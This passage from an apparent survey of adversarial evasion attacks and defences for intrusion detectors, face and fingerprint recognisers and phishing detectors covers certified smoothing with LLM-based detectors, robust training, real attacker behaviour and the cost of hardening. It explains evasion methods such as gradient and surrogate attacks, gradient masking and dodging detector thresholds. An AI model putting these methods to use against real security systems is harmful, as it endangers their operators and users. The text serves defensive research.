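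Yan and colleagues therefore combined CertTA with an anomaly detector. CertTA's guarantee covers small alterations, and large ones should look abnormal to the detector. They report that the combination worked consistently well against both.

The dilemma depends on how well the anomaly detector works. The demonstration that Yan and colleagues published with the paper produces the attack flows before training the anomaly detector, so the attack could not have adapted to it. That detector was Kitsune, which NetMasquerade usually evaded. NetMasquerade also evaded a different certified defence. An attacker who makes large changes that resemble ordinary traffic might therefore escape both halves of the system.

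### Smoothing only what the sender controls

In *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, Li (2026) adds noise only to features a sender can set directly, such as ports and the number of outgoing packets. Noise in the other features would protect against changes the sender cannot make, and it can make the detector's answer less stable. The detectors were two language models, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-8B, which Li trained to classify a flow from a written description of its features.

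The table gives certified accuracy, the share of flows that the system both classifies correctly and certifies at the stated radius. The last column uses a radius large enough to cover a change of 0.05 in every directly controllable feature at once. For n such features, this radius is 0.05√n, which is 0.187 for CIC-IDS-2018, where n = 14.

| Data set | Model | Certified at a radius of 0.05 | Certified for 0.05 in every feature |
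|---|---|---|---|
| CIC-IDS-2018 | LLaMA3-8B | 76.2% | 69.4% |
| CIC-IDS-2018 | Qwen3-8B | 67.5% | 55.0% |
| HIKARI-2021 | LLaMA3-8B | 81.7% | 65.0% |
| HIKARI-2021 | Qwen3-8B | 100% | 100% |
| RT-IoT2022 | LLaMA3-8B | 75.6% | 65.5% |
| RT-IoT2022 | Qwen3-8B | 69.0% | 64.9% |

These results depend on training the models with noise. Without it, certified accuracy on the first two data sets was between 14% and 57%. On RT-IoT2022, the usual two noisy copies of each training example were not enough, so the figures in the table come from models trained with four.

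Li's largest reported advantage over ordinary smoothing is 72 percentage points (76% against 4%), but the model in that comparison had never trained with noise in all its features. With a model that had, ordinary smoothing reached 57%. On HIKARI-2021 with LLaMA3-8B, ordinary smoothing did better than Li's method (99% against 82%). Adding noise to randomly chosen features gave an average of 72%, against 70% for the features Li treats as controllable by the attacker. The case for choosing those features therefore depends on whether they match what a real attacker can change.

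The guarantee covers only some of the changes an attacker can make. Sending an extra packet changes the outgoing packet count, which the guarantee covers, but it can also change statistics about the whole flow that Li classes as only indirectly controllable, and the guarantee assumes those stay fixed. The sender has complete control over a TCP flag, but switching it between 0 and 1 is a change of 1, more than twice the largest radius the system can certify at σ = 0.25.

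The method also takes a lot of computation. Each certificate requires 220 runs of a language model, and Li needed one to two hours on one graphics processor for each combination of model and data set, with at most 168 test flows in each. When the votes are too close, the system gives no answer, which happened for 8% of flows with LLaMA3-8B on CIC-IDS-2018. At that rate, the operator of a network with a million flows a day would have to decide what to do with 80,000 of them.

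### A smaller network as a defence

elShehaby and Matrawy (2025), in *Exploring the Effect of DNN Depth on Adversarial Attacks*, found that neural networks with fewer layers were harder to fool. They used FGSM on CSE-CIC-IDS2018. The table shows the share of hostile flows that each network still detected. The size of the change is in standard deviations of each feature.

| Hidden layers | No attack | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
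|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 99.8% | 93.3% | 70.0% |
| 2 | 100% | 97.8% | 88.5% | 53.3% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 95.6% | 43.1% | 28.5% |
| 4 | 100% | 95.4% | 53.9% | 32.5% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 59.2% | 24.6% | 0.0% |

Network depth made much less difference on images of handwritten digits than it did for the intrusion detector. Choosing the deepest network for the detector would have barely improved its ordinary accuracy but greatly reduced its accuracy under attack.

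*A No-Defense Defense*, from May 2026, extends this to about 2,200 configurations and adds the PGD and BIM attacks. It recommends a network with one hidden layer, about 30 features and the ReLU activation function, which outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive inputs unchanged. With large changes of 0.5, the attacks succeeded less than 30% of the time against this network, but more than half the time against adversarially trained networks with four or five hidden layers.

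Using fewer features plausibly helps under this kind of test. If a detector adds up 30 features with a weight of 0.1 each, an attacker who can change every feature by 0.1 can lower the score by 0.3. With 123 such features, the attacker could lower it by 1.23. But with only 12 features, the detectors were less accurate and sometimes easier to fool than with 30.

The advantage of ReLU is more doubtful, because the paper itself attributes it to gradient masking, where the gradient no longer helps the attacker find a successful change, although one may still exist. Suppose a hidden unit would lower the alarm score if its input were positive, and the input is now −0.1. ReLU outputs zero, and a tiny change to the input doesn't alter that, so the gradient through this unit is zero and a gradient attack can't use it. Raising the input by 0.3 would activate the unit. An attacker could find this change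 by trying larger steps, or by preparing the attack on a similar network with a smoother activation function.

The experiment included neither of these attacks, so the low success rate may partly reflect an attack that got stuck. The omission matters more because the paper argues that real attackers are more likely to make simple changes without using gradients. The comparison with adversarial training is also uneven, because the small network used 30 features and the deep networks used all 123. Adversarially training the small network too would show whether the recommended design can replace that defence or only complement it.

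### Why did the random forest collapse?

*Categorical Robustness Assessment*, from June 2026, compared three types of model on ACI-IoT-2023, a dataset of 1.23 million flows from household and other connected devices. The random forest was the most accurate without an attack, at 99.98%, but lost 73 percentage points when FGSM changed the features by only 0.01 standard deviations. A network that the paper calls convolutional, though it consists of six fully connected layers, kept an accuracy of 95.5%. The paper recommends this kind of network for hostile environments.

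The random forest did worst even though it faced an easier test than the neural networks. The researchers attacked the networks directly, but they tested the forest only with inputs prepared against one of those networks. Its weakness on these altered records is therefore real, and an attack designed for the forest could only have revealed more of it.

It is unclear whether real traffic could cause the same collapse, because the attack could change every feature, including the time of the flow and an arbitrary number identifying it. The random forest may have learned when certain attacks took place, which would help explain both its near-perfect accuracy and its sudden failure. Zaro's tree-based detectors resisted even an exact search, but they were tested on a different data set, against an attacker who could change only what a sender controls. The two results therefore don't show whether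 decision trees are robust.

The neural network's 95.5% is easier to overrate because a change of 0.01 is very small. In elShehaby and Matrawy's experiment, even the five-layer network still detected 99.9% of hostile flows after a change of 0.02. *Categorical Robustness Assessment* states that a model which withstands white-box attacks will necessarily resist weaker black-box ones. Gradient masking is the exception, since an attack transferred from another model may succeed where the direct attack fails. Such a result suggests that the white-box attack was not the worst case.

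The paper also offers CLEVER as evidence that does not depend on a particular attack. The original CLEVER measure estimates how far an input has to move before a model misclassifies it. The paper's formula instead averages the distances between flows of the same class. This calculation does not involve the model, so it gives the same result for all three models and cannot show which is more robust.

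### Robust training for faces

Adversarial training can also protect face recognisers. During training, an attack searches for the small change that moves a face's embedding closest to another person's, and the network learns to keep the two embeddings apart. Kilany and Mahfouz report that such models can resist the attacks they were trained on but remain vulnerable to other kinds and take longer to train. They also suggest that a white-box attack may fail because the model has already trained against it. But an adaptive attacker would rerun the attack on the hardened model. When Jin and Apostolaki did this with traffic classifiers, the attack still worked about half as often as before.

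A guarantee against small changes covers neither printed glasses nor an inserted packet, for much the same reason. A colour image of 112 by 112 pixels contains 37,632 numbers. If the frames cover 5% of the image and change each number there by 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, the total change has a length of about 22, roughly 70 times the radius of 0.32. Li mentions a form of smoothing that certifies images against changes confined to one patch. This matches a sticker or glasses more closely, but the patch has to be large enough to cover the whole object.

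Robust training can also make the recogniser worse at telling real people apart. A fair comparison keeps the FAR the same and measures the GAR, the share of rightful users each version accepts. Suppose robust training lowers the GAR from 99% to 96%. A service with 100,000 genuine logins a day would reject 3,000 more of them, which it would have to weigh against the attacks the training prevents. Raising the threshold instead would also reject more rightful users, and a strict threshold did not stop the face attack on Amazon's recogniser.

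### Cleaning or rejecting suspicious faces

Other defences process the image before recognition, without changing the recogniser. One kind trains a second classifier to detect altered images, and another tries to remove the alteration. Cleaning every image may also remove details that identify the person. Kilany and Mahfouz describe systems that clean only the images a detector has flagged, to avoid rejecting too many legitimate users.

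Suppose cleaning an image makes the recogniser reject 2% of the genuine users it would otherwise have accepted. Cleaning the images from 100,000 such logins would add 2,000 rejections. If the system cleans only the images that a detector flags, and the detector flags 2% of genuine images, it cleans 2,000 of them and adds about 40 rejections. However, the defence then depends on the detector. An adaptive attacker looks for an image that matches the victim and stays just below the detector's threshold, so the system never cleans it. Lowering the threshold makes the attack harder but sends more genuine images for cleaning.

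A liveness check similarly requires the impostor to find one input that both matches the victim and passes as live. The altered fingerprint images in the LivDet2025 competition were a fairly weak form of adaptation, since Orrù and colleagues prepared them without access to the systems. An attacker who could query the systems might do better.

An impostor can sometimes adapt to a liveness check without any computation, by switching to the kind of fake that the check misses most often. Tightening the threshold until it catches that kind too can mean rejecting many genuine users. In NIST's test, the best algorithm needed a 20% rejection rate for one kind of fake. At that rate, a service with 100,000 genuine logins a day would turn away 20,000 of them, and most services would probably accept more fakes instead. Fusion rules designed to account for fakes face the same limit, since any rule can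 reject only so many genuine users before people stop using the system.

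## What do real attackers do, and does the research model them?

Real attackers try to fool classifiers, and some succeed, but the recorded cases mostly involve simple tricks such as blurring a logo or animating a stolen photograph. Much of the research instead simulates attackers who use the model's gradient to calculate the best change to an input. Some researchers think this work is wasted effort, while others think it helps find weaknesses before attackers do.

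### What phishers do to a logo

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues looked for optimised attacks outside the laboratory. They first searched the AI Incident Database, which then held more than 1,600 reports of AI failures. The term "evasion" returned two results, and "adversarial machine learning" returned six.

They then examined data from a security company whose commercial detector looks for phishing in screenshots of web pages. In July 2022, the detector analysed hundreds of thousands of pages and marked 9,174 as uncertain, leaving them for human analysts to review. Two of the researchers went through about 4,600 of these to find 100 that might be adversarial examples. The pages they discarded differed from anything in the detector's training data, for instance because a company had a new logo.

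Of the 100 pages, 25 changed the style of the company's name, 23 blurred its logo, 20 cropped it, and 16 left the name out. Some pages combined several of these methods, which phishers have used for decades against software that reads text in images. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues think it unlikely that any of the pages came from gradient calculations, but concede that only the attackers could confirm this. They also wrote "We cannot prove it (yet)" on a slide about whether real attackers compute gradients when they presented *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023) at a conference.

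The sample makes optimised attacks hard to find. It contains only pages that the detector classified with low confidence, whereas a strong attack would make it classify a page as harmless with high confidence. The researchers also chose the 100 pages by eye, so they could have overlooked small changes to pixel values. The study is good evidence that phishers use simple tricks with some success, but much weaker evidence that they use only such tricks.

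### The cost of an attack

Attackers have little reason to use a sophisticated method if a blurred logo works. Apruzzese and colleagues quote the head of AI at the security company Sophos, who considers that the optimisation takes few resources compared with building a tool that produces varied attacks with no obvious common signature.

A 2021 competition shows that counting queries, as many research papers do, can be a misleading measure of an attacker's effort. Contestants had to alter ten phishing pages so that they looked the same but got past seven detectors, which returned a score for every query. Four teams got every page past every detector. The winners, two researchers from the security company Kaspersky, used 320 queries and finished on day 42. One person came third with 608 queries but finished on day 12. The slowest of these attacks therefore used the fewest queries, although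 the winners did not work the whole time, since they waited to see how their rivals were doing.

The fourth team used 9,982 queries, probably by automating most of the work. Automation can therefore replace human effort if the target tolerates thousands of attempts. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, trace much of the concern about adversarial attacks to the prospect of such automation. People have already found embarrassing flaws in AI systems by hand, and software could search much faster. Software could also do some of the expert work that made the winning entry slow, which would weaken the argument that attackers will stay with simple tricks because sophisticated ones take too much effort.

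An automated attacker may face several layers of defence, as spammers do on Facebook. One layer looks for automated activity, a second for fake or stolen accounts, and a third for behaviour unlike that of normal users. A classifier examines the content only after these checks. A blocked spammer can't tell which layer was responsible, and the same post may get different responses at different times. Most research on evasion tests only the equivalent of the content classifier.

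Apruzzese and colleagues also reviewed all 88 papers on attacking or defending machine learning at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Neural networks were the only models considered in 89% of the papers, and 63% used images, while 5% dealt with malware, phishing or intrusion detection. One in five tested a real system. More than a quarter did not mention costs, and according to the conference slides, only three gave a dollar amount.

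### How much access do outsiders have?

Surveys of people who build AI systems give a broader but less detailed picture. In *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) surveyed 139 practitioners and found that evasion and poisoning occur in practice. The respondents were more worried about ordinary security problems, such as access control and botnets. When they considered an attack irrelevant, it was often because their deployment made it infeasible.

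In a second survey, *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues asked 271 practitioners what outsiders could see and do. Only 4.1% reported that outsiders had access to both the model and its inputs, which a white-box evasion attack requires. Another 34.6% gave outsiders enough access for a black-box attack. These percentages measure access, not successful attacks, so a system in either group might still resist evasion.

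The next table compares the number of queries that respondents allowed with the number that 11 black-box attacks needed, according to an earlier review.

| Queries | Respondents who allow this many | Attacks that need this many |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | Not applicable |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% | 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 |
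| Unlimited | 15.6% | Not applicable |
| No answer | 19.1% | Not applicable |

Grosse and colleagues conclude that research often allows the attacker too many queries, because few systems set their limit at the number most attacks need. But an attack that needs 500 queries also works on a system with no limit. About 29% of respondents allowed at least 100 queries, and about 24% allowed at least 1,000, which is roughly the number at which NetMasquerade's training began to produce results. The face and voice attacks that needed 100 and 50 scores would have even more potential targets if those systems returned scores.

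The respondents worked in many industries, and only 13.7% of their companies were in cybersecurity. A typical NIDS probably allows no queries, and a login probably allows fewer than 100. The respondents also reported only the access they knew about. Raff and colleagues describe a face recognition service that left its code and training data open to anyone through a misconfigured web server. Its developers would presumably have reported that outsiders had no access.

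### Does retraining make the attacker's knowledge obsolete?

An intruder who does learn how a detector works still needs time to prepare the attack, and the operator may retrain the detector in the meantime. elShehaby and Matrawy (2026), in *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, tested how much retraining helps. They built three detectors from the CSE-CIC-IDS2018 data set and retrained them daily over three days, each time on a random sample of all the data so far. The training data contained no altered records.

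The simulated attacker had full knowledge of one day's model and used that knowledge to attack it and the next two versions. The table shows the share of hostile flows that each detector caught under PGD, the multi-step gradient attack.

| Detector | No attack | Current knowledge | Knowledge one day old | Knowledge two days old |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network | 100% | 50.1% | 89.6% | 86.1% |
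| Convolutional network | 100% | 92.0% | 96.9% | 98.2% |
| Linear SVM | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

elShehaby and Matrawy emphasise that overall accuracy recovered to more than 90% in every case. That is a large improvement, but the fully connected network still missed 10% to 14% of the altered flows, having missed almost none before the attack. An intruder who could send several flows would have a good chance of getting one through.

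The convolutional network's accuracy fell to 58.4% under the attack, although it still caught 92% of hostile flows. The researchers had altered the harmless traffic too, and the detector flagged roughly three-quarters of it. An intruder can't normally alter other people's traffic, so part of the recovery in accuracy comes from correcting false alarms that a real attack would not have caused.

Changes that had hidden every hostile flow from the linear SVM hid none a day later, so retraining must have shifted the model's weights a great deal. Retraining might change the model less on a working network, where consecutive days may differ less than the days in a staged data set.

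The attacker also didn't plan for retraining. An adaptive attacker could look for changes that fool several versions of the model, or aim further past the decision boundary. The experiment therefore suggests that regular retraining hinders an attacker with outdated knowledge, but doesn't show that it would stop one who expects the model to change. Retraining also requires the operator to check the new data for poisoning.

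Retraining would probably do little against an attacker who never studied the model. elShehaby and Matrawy consider random changes, such as adding between 1 and 100 bytes of padding to packets, the most practical attack on a NIDS. This attack requires no knowledge of the detector and no feedback, but it is unreliable, and the padding can make hostile traffic easier to detect.

### The case for testing against stronger attackers

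A worst-case test can be useful even if nobody is using the attack yet. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) argues that a defence has to withstand future attacks as well as existing ones. The paper examined nine defences accepted at ICLR, a machine learning conference, and circumvented seven. The designers of those seven learned of the weaknesses from other researchers instead of from attackers.

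Attackers don't need gradients to find the weaknesses that gradient attacks exploit. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes an attacker who tries random changes, keeps the best one and repeats. Gradients make this search more efficient by showing which parts of the input matter most. A developer can therefore use a gradient attack to quickly find errors that a patient attacker might find by trial and error.

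Outsiders have also evaded commercial products. Two of the eight cases that Raff and colleagues review involve the antivirus product Cylance and a spam filter from Proofpoint. Cylance's software contained a list meant to prevent false alarms, and material from that list made malicious files look harmless. Proofpoint's filter added information to emails, and outsiders could use it to train a copy of the filter and prepare an attack on that copy. In both cases, the people who found the weakness reported it. Other parts of Proofpoint's system still worked. These cases show that surrogate attacks can work against real products, but not that criminals have used them.

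*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* repeated in May 2026 that there was no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade intrusion detection. But successful evasion produces no alert, so most cases could go unrecorded. If intruders evaded classifiers 1,000 times in a year, victims later discovered 5% of the intrusions, and investigators worked out how the classifier had failed in 2% of those, only one case would be on record.

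The success of low-effort methods is better evidence that optimised attacks are rare, since it gives attackers a reason not to bother optimising. But that reason lasts only as long as the low-effort methods work. Raff and colleagues expect that if a company improves only its ordinary security, attacking the model will eventually become the easiest way in.

### A stolen face and $77 million

The clearest case of biometric fraud in Raff and colleagues' review involved a tax office in China that used face recognition to validate invoices. The attackers stole people's photographs and used deepfakes to make the faces respond as a live person would. They then submitted invoices under the stolen identities and obtained $77 million, according to a 2021 report in the *Wall Street Journal*.

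The attackers needed a convincing image of the victim but no knowledge of the recogniser's gradients. Tests with fakes and injected recordings are therefore much closer to this fraud than experiments that make small changes to pixels. The amount stolen also depended on how the office handled invoices after someone had passed the face check, so it doesn't measure how easily the check failed.

Raff and colleagues are less worried about a printed sticker on a hat that stops a face recogniser from identifying the wearer. The sticker worked much less well on other recognisers, and a conspicuous one may attract unwanted attention. The second objection holds where a guard is watching, but it may not hold at an unattended camera.

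One attack on speaker verification plays an interfering sound while the impostor talks. It apparently works only in a room of known size and at a particular distance from the microphone. A service that accepts calls only from registered phone numbers would block most such attempts without changing the voice recogniser.

Malware authors also prefer simple methods. They can use readily available "packing" tools to disguise a program's contents from antivirus software, without studying the classifier. Encryption also helps network intruders evade payload inspection, but not detectors that use flow statistics.

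### When hardening the classifier pays

Raff and colleagues compare the cost of attacks with the cost of the extra mistakes that a hardened model makes. Let A be the ordinary model's accuracy, z the accuracy lost by hardening it, and p the share of inputs that are attacks. An ordinary error costs c_n and a successful attack costs c_a. Leaving out the cost of building the hardened model, hardening pays if

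c_a p(A − z) > c_n(1 − p)z

The left side is the damage that hardening prevents, and the right side is the damage from the additional errors on ordinary inputs. If the two kinds of error are equally harmful, the condition becomes z < pA. If the unhardened model is 95% accurate and attacks make up 1% of inputs, the hardened model has to be at least 94.05% accurate.

Robust training lowered the face login's GAR from 99% to 96%, which added 3,000 rejections a day. If each rejection costs the service $1 and there are ten attacks a day, hardening saves money only if a successful attack costs more than about $310, which it easily might for a bank.

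This calculation favours hardening because it assumes every attack defeats the ordinary model and almost none defeats the hardened one. If hardening only halves the number of successful attacks, as it roughly did for the traffic classifiers trained with PANTS, the break-even cost rises to about $600. The formula also treats p as fixed, but attackers who find a method that works will use it more often.

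Raff and colleagues recommend estimating p by thoroughly checking a random sample of decisions. If 3,000 randomly chosen logins include no attacks, the service's operator can be 95% confident that p is below about 0.1%. At 100,000 logins a day, there could still be about 100 attacks daily. The audit also needs information the classifier didn't have, or it may miss the same fakes.

### Spending on the rest of the system

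A measure outside the classifier may prevent the same attacks for less. Suppose the service asks for a physical security key only when a login comes from a new device or involves a large payment. If this happens 500 times a day at a cost of $2 each, and stops nine of the ten attacks, the service pays about $111 for each attack it prevents, much less than $600. This holds only if attackers can't avoid triggering the check.

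The best measure depends on what the attack needs:

| What the attack needs | What to pay for first | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Many answers from the system | Limits on attempts, and no visible scores | An attack prepared on a copy |
| A convincing fake of one person | A physical key, issued after an identity check in person | Theft of both the key and the trait |
| Control of the data between sensor and matcher | A trusted device and protected transmission | A fake shown to the sensor |
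| Up-to-date knowledge of the model | Regular retraining on checked data | Random changes and adaptive attacks |

For the tax office, Raff and colleagues suggest fingerprints as an improvement and a cryptographic key, issued in person, as a better one. The key is much stronger because a deepfake doesn't help an attacker reproduce it, whereas one fingerprint system in the LivDet2025 competition accepted half of the fakes.

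Grosse and colleagues call limits on attempts straightforward to add but warn against relying on them as the only protection, because someone can change the setting later. The operator also has to count attempts across the whole service, not only for each account.

A NIDS operator has a harder choice, because automatic blocking gives the intruder feedback, while only sending an alert lets the traffic through. Facebook's varied responses suggest a compromise in which the operator blocks the most dangerous traffic immediately and delays or varies the response to the rest. An independent check on the computers themselves can also catch an intruder whose traffic looks harmless.

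Hardening is more worthwhile when attackers can get the classifier itself, as with antivirus software sold to the public, because limits on attempts then have no effect. Raff and colleagues also recommend considering it for governments, banks and companies that supply models to many customers, since a single successful attack on any of these can justify a lot of preparation.
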